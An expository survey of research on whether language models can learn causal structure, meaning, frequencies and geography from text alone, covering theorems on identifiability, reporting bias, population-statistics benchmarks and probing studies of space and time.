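The learner in the rain example has only a table. Text also contains sentences like "we hosed the patio every day in July and it never rained", which reports an intervention, and "wet ground doesn't cause rain", which states the answer. According to a corollary of the theorem, answering questions about acting requires knowledge at the level of acting or higher. Reports of experiments provide such knowledge, so the theorem does not show that text lacks causal structure.

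Learning causes from text requires some assumption about writers, for example that people who report experiments mostly tell the truth. The theorem also applies to the larger system that includes the writers, and a corpus is only an observation of that system. The text cannot rule out a world in which nobody ran the hose experiments and writers invented them with the same frequencies. A chemist reading a journal faces the same problem, so it is not specific to language models.

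*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to raise a different doubt. Even with correct causal assumptions, a learner can't work out the effects of actions without the right observed frequencies. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee a model's answers about interventions if it has those frequencies wrong. This is right for a learner that calculates effects from frequencies, as someone would have to do with the town diary of pills and headaches. But a model whose training text includes the results of a randomized trial can report what the pills do even if it has no information about how many people take them.

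### The kernel obstruction

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make the much stronger claim that neither fine-tuning a language model nor showing it examples in its prompt can enable it to separate causal structures that produce similar observations, however much data it gets. If that held for ordinary text, reports of experiments might be of little use to a model.

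Their theorem is about kernel predictors. A kernel predictor turns each input into a list of features by a fixed recipe, then scores the input with a weighted sum of those features. Learning changes only the weights, whose overall size the theorem caps at B. If two inputs have a normalized similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

B κ √(2δ),

where κ caps the size of the feature lists. The proof is short. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference in scores is at most the size of the weights times the distance between the two feature lists, and similar inputs have a small distance. With B and κ both equal to 1 and δ = 0.0002, the scores differ by no more than 0.02.

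Roy and Parbhoo apply this to puzzles that contain a list of which of d variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a question about a causal relation. The list contains about d² statements, while the right and wrong answers differ in only a few tokens at the end. So δ shrinks like 1/d², and the largest possible gap between the scores shrinks like 1/d.

The inequality holds, but it doesn't cover these puzzles, which contain only correlations and independences, with no reports of interventions. Fixed features also poorly describe how a language model learns from a corpus. They correspond to what theorists call the lazy regime, in which training barely changes a network's features. Roy and Parbhoo themselves note that networks must leave this regime to learn new representations.

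A bigger problem is that the bound applies to any short answer that follows a long enough text, not just to answers about causes. The same reasoning would imply that no model can tell whether a long document opens with the word "Suppose", but language models do this easily.

The paper's main example adds to the confusion. Roy and Parbhoo define near-misses as structures that imply slightly different observations, but their example compares a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, with a fork, in which B causes both A and C. These two structures imply exactly the same independences, so the puzzle's text is identical for both and no method could tell them apart from it. This is another instance of the causal hierarchy theorem and doesn't depend on kernels.

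The experiments don't support the claim either. In the proposed method, a model answers many small questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A, while a separate program updates the odds on each candidate structure. On puzzles with up to six variables, this raises one model's score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100, but a small model scores 92.0 with fine-tuning, the method the theorem is supposed to rule out. Fine-tuning does much worse on bigger puzzles, with 35.1% accuracy at 21 to 24 variables. However, the correct answer to every question in that test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

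### Learning from truthful assertions

Theorems about language start from explicit assumptions about writers. The most generous is that writers truthfully answer anything the learner asks. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) adopt this assumption in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* to examine an argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who doubted that a system could learn what programs do just by reading code. Others had replied that code often contains tests such as "assert x == 3", which programmers write because they expect them to pass. Each such test is a small piece of evidence that two expressions have the same value.

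In the formal version, the learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must represent each expression so that a second program, without the oracle, can tell which expressions have the same value in any given context.

If every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, this is always possible. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals the target, stopping at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the target's representation. In arithmetic, "2+2", "1+3" and "4" would all get the position of "4".

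Recovering the meaning of expressions from text may be impossible if their values can depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages whose programs print whether a number n is less than a secret number M. The number n varies from program to program, while M is fixed for each language and may be infinite. The learner must represent "n is less than M" in a way that shows when it is equivalent to "True". Suppose M is infinite and the learner tries values of n up to 1,000. The expression is true every time. But it would also have been true every time if M were 1,001, and in that language it is false from n = 1,001 onward. The learner can't tell the two languages apart from these results, so its representation will be wrong for one of them.

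This impossibility result holds only when numbers can be arbitrarily large and the learner may make no errors. If n can't exceed a million, a learner that halves the range with each question needs about 20 questions. A person would fail the unlimited version too. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

The possibility result shows that truthful testimony can replace contact with the things expressions refer to. It also holds for relations between meanings other than equality. But an oracle that truthfully answered questions about causes would make learning causes trivial, and real corpora are far less complete and reliable than such an oracle.

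### Entailment from frequencies alone

Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen later studied a learner without the oracle. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, the learner has only the exact probabilities of texts. The goal is to determine from them whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is.

The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose the weather is dry, drizzling or pouring, each for a third of the writers. At each step, a writer can stop or write any true sentence from "It is dry", "It is raining" and "It is pouring". Writers in a downpour have three options, and everyone else has two.

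The texts "It is pouring. It is raining." and "It is pouring. It is pouring." then each have probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. "It is raining. It is pouring." also has probability 1/27, but "It is raining. It is raining." is more than three times as likely, because people in a drizzle write it too. From these probabilities, a learner that has never seen weather could work out that pouring entails raining but raining does not entail pouring.

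The general proof works the same way. Whenever x is true, a speaker who has said x is as likely to say any other true sentence next as to repeat x. So "x, y" is as probable as "x, x" unless somebody believes x without believing y, in which case "x, y" is less probable.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. A more realistic version follows principles from the philosopher Paul Grice, and its speakers prefer sentences that are informative and cheap to produce. If x entails y, then for these speakers

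p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop).

Both sides compare adding y with stopping when y would tell the listener nothing new, either because x has already implied it (left) or because the speaker has just said it (right). The two ratios therefore depend only on the effort of saying y, which is the same on both sides. The original theorem also included the converse, that equal ratios imply entailment, but an erratum qualified this because the ratios can also match when x and y nearly contradict each other.

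Even for ideal speakers, estimating these probabilities by counting takes a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences when the sentences tested have four words, and about 10¹⁷ when they have ten, according to the paper. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on roughly 10¹⁰ sentences. A language model might do better by generalizing, but the test depends on texts in which someone says the same thing twice. Such texts are rare, so training does little to make a model's estimates of their probabilities accurate.

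The paper also proves a more general theorem, that text probabilities determine any relation between meanings if, for any two candidate assignments of meaning, some text is more probable under one than under the other. This is the identifiability condition from the measurement argument, applied to meanings. But the proof doesn't give a method for working out the relation from those probabilities, and there may be no computable method.

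A theory that every writer shares could make the test give a wrong result. If all writers believed that bad air always brings fever, the test would wrongly count a sentence about bad air as entailing one about fever. The proofs avoid this by assuming that every possible state of belief is held by at least some writers, which may not be true of a real corpus.

### What happened with real models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the Gricean test on language models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment. The score separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better tended to separate the pairs better.

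But the test mostly worked in the opposite direction from the one expected. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, so entailed continuations should have lower probabilities than other continuations, but the models gave them higher ones. The test worked in the expected direction only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

Merrill and colleagues searched real text for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After manual checking, they found such sentences at rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce one at most about once in 100,000 sentences. Of the examples they examined, 44% were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then added for emphasis that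 it was not an orange.

They first assumed that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but this didn't explain the reversal. A better candidate is that people like to give reasons before a conclusion because the reasons make the conclusion easier to take in. They also allow that the models' estimates of some probabilities may be wrong.

This case is like the unlabeled logarithmic display. The text distribution carries information about entailment, but a learner that decoded it with a plausible theory of speakers would have got the sign wrong. Merrill and colleagues could discover the reversal because they had labeled examples.

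### Meaning, context and utterance

Cheng and Cotterell prove a limit that holds for any amount of text and any way of processing it. In their model a speaker in some context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. A listener who knows the context as well as the words can usually work out the meaning. Someone with only the words faces a total uncertainty of

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

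Here H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is the information the context adds beyond the words.

Suppose a note on a kitchen table reads "Put it back", and "it" is equally likely to be any of four things. The words leave two bits of uncertainty, which looking around the kitchen would remove. Someone who sees only the note can't guess right more than a quarter of the time.

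Cheng and Cotterell generalize this with Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often a guess can be right when uncertainty remains. For a finite set of k possible meanings,

P(correct) ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h) / log₂(k − 1),

where h, which is at most one bit, is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Putting the note's numbers into the formula gives exactly one quarter. The limit holds for a network's internal activity as well, because the network computes that activity from the words. For continuous meanings, such as shades of color, they choose a set of well-separated points and ask which one is nearest to the intended meaning. Anyone who could guess the shade closely enough could also pick the right point, so the finite limit applies again.

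These proofs need very few assumptions, but their conclusion is easy to overstate. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, so the limit for an utterance on its own is too strict for a model that reads the whole conversation. If the note had come after a page about the milk, most of the uncertainty would be gone. Only the uncertainty that no surrounding text resolves would remain.

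The theorem also concerns what one speaker meant on one occasion. More text from other kitchens doesn't help with that, because each note has its own meaning. But causal structure stays the same from one text to the next, so more text can help reveal it. Similarly, a million tosses of a biased coin leave the next toss uncertain but show very precisely how biased the coin is. A model could therefore have learned that milk spoils outside the fridge even if it can't work out what "it" refers to in a particular note.

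### Hidden variables

Statisticians would call the text distribution a marginal. It is what remains of the joint distribution over contexts, meanings and utterances after summing over everything unrecorded. A learner can recover a hidden feature only if that feature is identifiable from the marginal.

Whether causes can be recovered from text sometimes depends on how many observations a learner considers at once. Suppose that half of all towns are malarial, and that a writer mentions fever with probability 0.8 in a malarial town and 0.2 elsewhere. In a rival account, 36% of towns are malarial, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.275. If writers in the same town write independently, the two accounts give the same frequencies for single writers and pairs. In both, half of all writers mention fever, and two writers from the same town both mention it 34% of the time. But three writers from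 the same town all mention fever 26% of the time in the first account and about 27.6% in the rival one.

*Masked prediction tasks* (2022) proves a similar contrast for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. Learning to predict one token from another does not determine those probabilities, even for several pairs of positions, but learning to predict two tokens jointly from a third does, under certain assumptions about the model. The key step in the proof uses Kruskal's theorem about factoring tables of numbers. A two-way table can split into factors in many ways, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, but a three-way table that meets Kruskal's conditions splits in only one way.

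This is encouraging for language models, which predict from long stretches of text. Simple word vectors use only pairwise counts, but these can still reveal a surprising amount about time and place.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies next-token prediction itself. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token, and analyzes when prediction determines those concepts up to an equivalence class, a set of solutions that are indistinguishable given the data. The analysis relies in part on the observation that a given token usually comes from only a few concepts, while each concept can produce many tokens.

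*All or None* (2024) considers next-token predictors that turn the context into one vector and each possible next token into another. The probability of a token depends on the product of the two. Doubling every context vector and halving every token vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, so even perfect predictions don't determine the vectors. The paper characterizes how much two models with identical predictions can differ internally, even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

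A learner can recover the hidden concepts without recovering the causal relations between them. In the rain example, the learner had perfect measurements of both variables and still couldn't tell which caused the other. If a learner recovers only mixtures of the concepts, such as one quantity for rain plus wetness and another for rain minus wetness, it isn't clear what acting on one of those quantities would mean. The hidden concepts may also be the writer's opinions rather than facts about the world.

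### Agents that cope with interventions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions even after someone has intervened in its environment. They prove that, in almost all environments meeting their conditions, an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal model from the agent's decisions under enough different interventions.

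The main step of the proof is to look for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent that cannot see the sky bets on whether it is raining and gets a point for each correct bet. Someone tells it that a hose made the ground wet. We can tell from a good agent's bet alone whether rain causes wetness or wetness causes rain. In the first case, the chance of rain is still 0.3, so the agent bets against rain. In the second, the chance is 0.79, so it bets on rain.

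To get the exact probability, the experimenter adds a rainmaker who forces it to rain with some probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which passes one half when q is 2/7. So an agent that changes its bet at 2/7 shows that it puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Repeating this with other variables and other interventions fills in the rest of the model. If the agent makes small mistakes, the method yields an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the mistakes shrink.

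The proof assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, that its decisions don't affect the other variables that matter to the outcome, and that different circumstances call for different decisions. Here, an agent has "learned" a causal model if the model can be recovered from its behavior, even if the agent doesn't store it in any recognizable form.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that sufficiently general competence requires causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that predicting text is enough to produce that competence. Next-token training rewards accuracy on the text distribution, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that make good decisions under a wide range of interventions, including ones nobody has written about. Text describes many interventions, and a model that predicted all of those descriptions well would partly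 meet this requirement. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on text gets a model further than that. The cleanest ones use small models trained on sequences from artificial worlds whose causal rules the experimenters know.

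## How often things are written about and how often they happen

The proofs about learning from text depend on assumptions about what people choose to write. Researchers have studied those choices by measuring reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens.

Suppose a town has 1,000 bananas, 950 yellow and 50 green. Writers rarely bother to say that a banana is yellow, so they mention only 1% of the yellow ones, compared with 20% of the green ones. On average, they mention 9.5 yellow bananas and 10 green ones. Green bananas make up 5% of the bananas but 51% of the mentions.

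A reader who knows the mention rates can recover the true shares, since 9.5/0.01 is 950 and 10/0.2 is 50. In fact the ratio of the two rates is enough, because

green-to-yellow ratio in text = green-to-yellow ratio in the world × (green mention rate / yellow mention rate).

Without that ratio, the reader can't work out what share of the bananas are green. If writers mentioned both colors equally readily, the same text would come from a town where 51% of the bananas are green. If they mentioned green ones five times as readily, the share would be 17%. More text wouldn't help, because ten such towns would produce mentions in the same proportion, 95 of yellow and 100 of green. If writers never mentioned yellow bananas, even a reader who knew this couldn't work out how many there were.

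### When the bias changes relations too

In this example, the bias distorts only how common each color is, whereas causal structure concerns how things depend on each other. Suppose 90% of green bananas are hard, compared with 10% of yellow ones. If color alone determines which bananas writers describe, the same percentages hold in the text. The text has far too many green bananas, but the relation between color and hardness is unchanged.

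People also write about things because they are surprising, and this distorts text statistics more. Suppose writers describe 20% of the bananas that defy expectation (hard yellow ones and soft green ones) and 1% of the rest.

| | In the town | Average mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and soft | 855 | 8.55 |
| Yellow and hard | 95 | 19 |
| Green and soft | 5 | 1 |
| Green and hard | 45 | 0.45 |

Now 69% of the yellow bananas in the text are hard, compared with 31% of the green ones, so the relation has reversed. Someone who wanted a hard banana and trusted these counts would wait for it to turn yellow.

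The effect of reporting bias on the claim that text statistics reveal the structure of the world depends on why people mention things and whether the text shows any sign of their reasons. For example, someone describing an unusual combination would probably write "yellow but still hard", and readers can infer from the "but" that yellow usually goes with soft.

### Counts from the web

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) challenged the assumption that the more often people write about something, the more often it happens. This assumption was common among people who built programs to extract general knowledge from text. Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006.

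| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

In text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", "inhaled" nearly six times as often as "exhaled", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme ran an extraction program called Knext on books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. It found about 935,000 instances of the claim that people can have eyes, but only 1,568 of the claim that they can have a spleen.

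These counts are crude because they are counts of strings. A thousand articles may be about one murder, and a count of "breathed" leaves out "breathing". Gordon and Van Durme didn't try to model the bias accurately, since that would require real frequencies for many kinds of events, but they did have official figures for vehicle crashes in the United States in 2006.

| | Crashes | Miles traveled per crash | Mentions of crashes or accidents |
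|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

That works out to 0.4 mentions for each car crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and about 7,300 for each plane crash. The individual rates mean little because the web text covers many years and countries, but comparing them suggests that people write thousands of times as much about a plane crash as about a car crash. The writers in the invented banana example favored green by a factor of only 20.

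Gordon and Van Durme give several explanations for the mention rates, which don't follow a single rule such as "the rarer, the more often mentioned". People tend to leave out what their readers expect, but they also report unsurprising things that they value. An article on a forest fire will count the homes destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. Unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial, like a scratch on someone's arm. The rates also differ between sports pages, celebrity magazines and encyclopedias, so anyone estimating real frequencies from text would need a separate correction for each kind of fact in each kind of text.

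People rarely state some of what they know, because they learned it before they could talk or along with the language. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include that solid objects tend to keep their shape, that nobody can grab something out of reach, and that a person can't walk through a wall. This is a difficulty for the claim that text statistics reveal the structure of the world, since much of this knowledge is about what can and can't cause something.

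### Clues that correct the counts

Text can reflect knowledge that the writer doesn't state. A person who writes "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "The tree had no branches" would be a strange thing to write if trees didn't usually have them. And "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

Gordon and Schubert used simple text patterns to build a collection of everyday events, each with a rough estimate of how often it happens. For example, a program can infer from "I hadn't slept in days" that people normally sleep at least once a day, because the writer treats going without sleep for days as remarkable. The program doesn't need to count mentions of sleep.

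Because of these clues, word counts are a poor guide to how much information text contains. A program that counted only whether "glass", "dropped" and "break" occur together would not distinguish the glass that survived from one that shattered. A model that predicts the next token can predict better by distinguishing them, because "I dropped the glass, and it" and "I dropped the glass, but it" have different likely continuations. To predict both well, it has to learn what writers expect to happen to dropped glasses.

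The clues correct only some of the distortion. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people refer to a "plane that crashed" far more often than to a "plane that landed". The clues also show what writers expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Before germ theory, a doctor could have written "He slept beside the marsh but never caught the fever", and a reader would have learned only that the doctor thought marshes caused the fever.

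### Early language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models partly corrected the bias and partly worsened it. Because models generalize from related cases, they gave better estimates than the corpus did for common things that people seldom mention. But they overestimated very rare things even more than the corpus did. Among everyday actions, the models improved on raw counts for blinking and eating, did worse for breathing and thinking, and exaggerated how often people die.

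In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) studied the mismatch between how often an object's colors are written about and how often they occur. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". To measure color without relying on text, they paid people online to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors, then converted each object's ratings into shares.

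The counts fit the idea that people omit the obvious. A color word came before about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any color, such as shirts, but before only 6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots. Paik and colleagues then had 14 text-only models, including versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, complete sentences like "Most bananas are __". The models' color predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the book counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings.

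Paik and colleagues' results are less decisive than their conclusion that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone. For objects with one typical color, the models on average correlated less with the raters' judgments than the raw counts did, but the best version of RoBERTa correlated more (0.48 against 0.42). The ratings are also rough. Lemons are rated only 73% yellow, perhaps because a five-point scale makes it hard to express how rare a purple lemon is.

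The models were also small. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger ones, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colors of objects. They did significantly better than small models. Google's summary, *Are ever larger octopi still influenced by reporting biases?*, adds that the larger models' answers departed from the co-occurrence counts and came closer to human judgment. This is good evidence against an inherent limit, at least for color. Large enough models could correct for the counts using something else in the text, whether explicit statements or indirect clues.

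Color may be an easy case, because encyclopedias and children's books state that bananas are yellow, but reference books don't list which of two ordinary events is more likely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and describes the earlier models as only partly overcoming it.

### Whether scale removes the bias

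The strongest recent claim that scale does not help concerns models trained on images and captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) argues that captions systematically leave out where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog" or "there are no parrots".

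Researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, for words such as "left of", then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions expressed a spatial relation, 0.1% negation, 0.2% time and 1.7% counting.

Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The versions differed in size, number of available captions and number of training examples. Greater scale didn't improve spatial or temporal judgments. It helped very slightly with negation and clearly helped with counting, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. One of the bigger versions chose the right spatial caption 26% of the time, where chance is 25%. It scored 13% on negation, well below chance, because these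 models tend to ignore the word "not".

A captioning experiment supports the explanation that people can supply this information but choose not to. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a well-known caption collection, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% referred to time. When the instructions asked for such information, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

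The claim about scale is less certain. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, so the information was present, and a different kind of model might have learned more from it. Other researchers blame the matching task itself, which may be too easy to require attention to word order. Scale did help LLaVA-1.5, which writes answers instead of matching captions. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 38% on spatial relations, and its 13-billion-parameter version scored 62%.

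Commercial models from 2024 did far better still. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial relations, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on time, though only 65% on negation. Their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data. Web captions are unusually sparse in detail. Furniture instructions, by contrast, often use "left of", and general training text includes many of them.

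### A benchmark of population statistics

Color tests have an obvious right answer. Plečko and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether models know less obvious frequencies, such as how many people in a given age group have diabetes. They used ten large datasets about the United States population:

- the Census Bureau's survey of work, income and education
- four federal surveys covering health examinations, health behavior, medical spending, and drug use
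- a survey of household finances and another of social attitudes
- government figures on college degrees, occupations and arrests

They made 169 tasks from these. In 75 of them, the question depends on one characteristic, such as age. The other 94 have yes-or-no answers and combine two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income.

A typical question is "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". The researchers compared the survey with the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B", rather than grading its choice. If the model gave 0.01 to "A" and 0.03 to "B", they took this as an estimate that 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. Since models can favor whichever option comes first, they repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

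To score a task, they added up the differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones over all the answers, then averaged over groups of people, giving larger groups more weight. Call the result D. A model gets 100 if its D is so small that sampling error in the survey could explain it. It gets zero if it does no better than an uninformed strategy. For most purposes the score is

100 × (1 − D for the model / D for the best uninformed strategy).

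One uninformed strategy is to give every answer the same probability. In the yes-or-no tasks with several characteristics, another is to put all the probability on the answer that is more common overall.

Suppose 20% of every group has some condition. Always answering "no" gives a D of 0.4, because it is off by 0.2 on "yes" and by 0.2 on "no". A model that estimates 30% has a D of 0.2 and scores 50. One that estimates 40% scores zero. The scale is stricter for rare conditions. If the true rate is 2%, an estimate of 4% scores zero.

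Plečko and colleagues tested mainly models with downloadable weights, from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the results from May 2025, the best average score on tasks with one characteristic was 28 out of 100. On tasks with several, Microsoft's Phi-4 had the best average, 17. Plečko and colleagues later revised the 28 to 22 but left the 17 unchanged.

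The models did best on arrests, degrees, occupations and census questions. For three of these four sources, the government publishes the relevant tables online, so the models may have read the answers. A check for memorized questions found no sign of memorization, but it might not detect a model that had learned from the tables.

### Knowing a rate without answering in proportion to it

A model could encode the exact share of 16-year-olds who have used marijuana and still do badly on this test. If most of them haven't, the best answer to the question is "no", and a model that puts all its probability on "no" scores zero, the same as the uninformed strategy. Meteorologists would fail in the same way if they were asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" on a hundred days with a 30% chance of rain and were expected to answer "yes" on 30 of them.

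In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three sets of probabilities that researchers often confuse. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often writers put "heads" there, which may be 90% if writers prefer heads. A model that guesses the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because heads is more likely. Only a model that reports the chance of heads should give 60%.

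Training on raw text pushes a model toward matching how often things are written about, and further training on helpful answers pushes it toward always giving the most likely answer. Wagner and Abend use green bananas as an example. A model that puts "green" before "banana" may be correctly describing how people write, so this alone doesn't show that it is wrong about bananas.

Plečko and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and also asked for the probabilities directly, by having the model choose among 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five percentage points. The best score on the simpler tasks became 41. On the tasks with several characteristics, scores rose from 17 to 33 for Phi-4, from 13 to 33 for Google's Gemma 3, and from 7 to 27 for the larger Llama 3, although the smaller Llama 3 did worse. So the models had learned more about the probabilities than their yes-or-no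 answers showed. The question format accounts for part of the 83-point shortfall, but the best model was still 67 points short when asked directly.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only with direct questions, on 63 of the harder tasks. Both models beat the open models but scored below 46, the average for a strategy that gives the true overall rate for every group. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 of these tasks, and letting it search the web didn't raise any of those scores. Both models date from spring 2025 and are the newest in the published results, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

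The strategy of giving every group the overall rate outscored the models, but it starts with that rate, while the models had to estimate it. Suppose a condition affects 10% of younger people and 30% of older people, in two groups of equal size. Giving 20% for both scores 50. A model that estimates 25% and 45% scores 25, though it gets the difference between the groups right and the other strategy misses it. The average scores therefore don't show how accurately models estimate differences between groups. This weakens Plečko and colleagues' argument from the causal hierarchy theorem, since many answers about interventions depend more on those differences than on the overall level.

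Reporting bias may not explain the low scores either. To see what models would learn from text that matched real-world frequencies, Plečko and colleagues drew 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and had another model write a short story about each. One was about Ethan, a 22-year-old bookstore worker who had never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. The stories mention what people haven't done as reliably as what they have, which ordinary writing almost never does.

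After training on these stories, the smaller Llama 3 gave better direct estimates on 6 of the 10 tasks with one characteristic, and a Mistral model improved on 3. Neither improved on any of the 33 harder tasks. A second set of stories, based on the health-behavior survey, gave mixed results. This was a hard test for small models, because with 2,500 stories, some combinations of age, sex, race and education would have included very few people. But the models mostly failed to learn the frequencies even though the text had them right, so in this case correcting how often the text mentioned things would not have fixed the problem.

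## How word co-occurrence encodes time and place

Text carries a lot of information about where and when things happen, even though it can be a poor guide to how often they happen. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra", through Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text. They then trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each person's year of death, from the models' internal activity. On names held back for testing, probes of the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates around the world and 84% of the variation in years of death. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36%.

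Researchers have found that the months form a circle in a language model's activity, with December next to January. Few sentences state a city's coordinates, and hardly any describe the calendar as a circle, so it isn't obvious how a model learns the locations of cities or the circular order of the months.

### Maps from newspapers

Much simpler methods produce a rough version of the map. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) sampled three American newspapers and gave each word a vector based on the paragraphs it appeared in. They then used a program to arrange 50 large US cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors were close together. The plane's two axes correlated with true longitude and latitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on paper from memory, the average positions they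 marked correlated with the true ones at about 0.8.

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which alone might have produced the map. So Louwerse and Zwaan then counted how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in the trillion-word web collection that Gordon and Van Durme later used to study reporting bias. The correlations were weak, at 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, but nobody had designed the text or the method to encode a map. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) controlled word co-occurrence experimentally and found that standard distributional models depend on it to reproduce maps.

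The newspapers reflected the sizes of cities even better than their locations. The number of times a newspaper mentioned a city correlated with the city's population at between 0.61 and 0.85. There were some large errors, though. The *New York Times* sample mentioned Las Vegas 209 times and El Paso 14 times, although El Paso had about twice as many people. The students also overestimated Las Vegas and underestimated El Paso. On average they guessed that Las Vegas had 1.5 million people, almost six times the true figure, and that El Paso had 384,000.

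### How much of a map the models have

A probe can score well even if a model's activity encodes only which country each place is in, because the probe can learn from its training examples where each country lies. It would then put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving one country at a time out of the training examples. For the largest model, their measure of error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models represent location and not just country.

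*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) strengthens the doubt. Using the average position of places in a country as the guess for each place there accounts for about 96% of the variation in coordinates, more than any of the Llama 2 probes. Within countries, the smallest Llama 2 model's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

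Barenholtz also ran the probes on fixed word vectors, which come from co-occurrence statistics and don't change with context. The averaged vectors of the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, accounted for 79%. Their typical error was still about 2,450 kilometers, compared with 760 for the Llama model.

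Some of the words behind these predictions are easy to interpret. The vectors for names of places farther east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of places farther west are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. None of these words gives a location, but a probe can combine many such associations to predict one.

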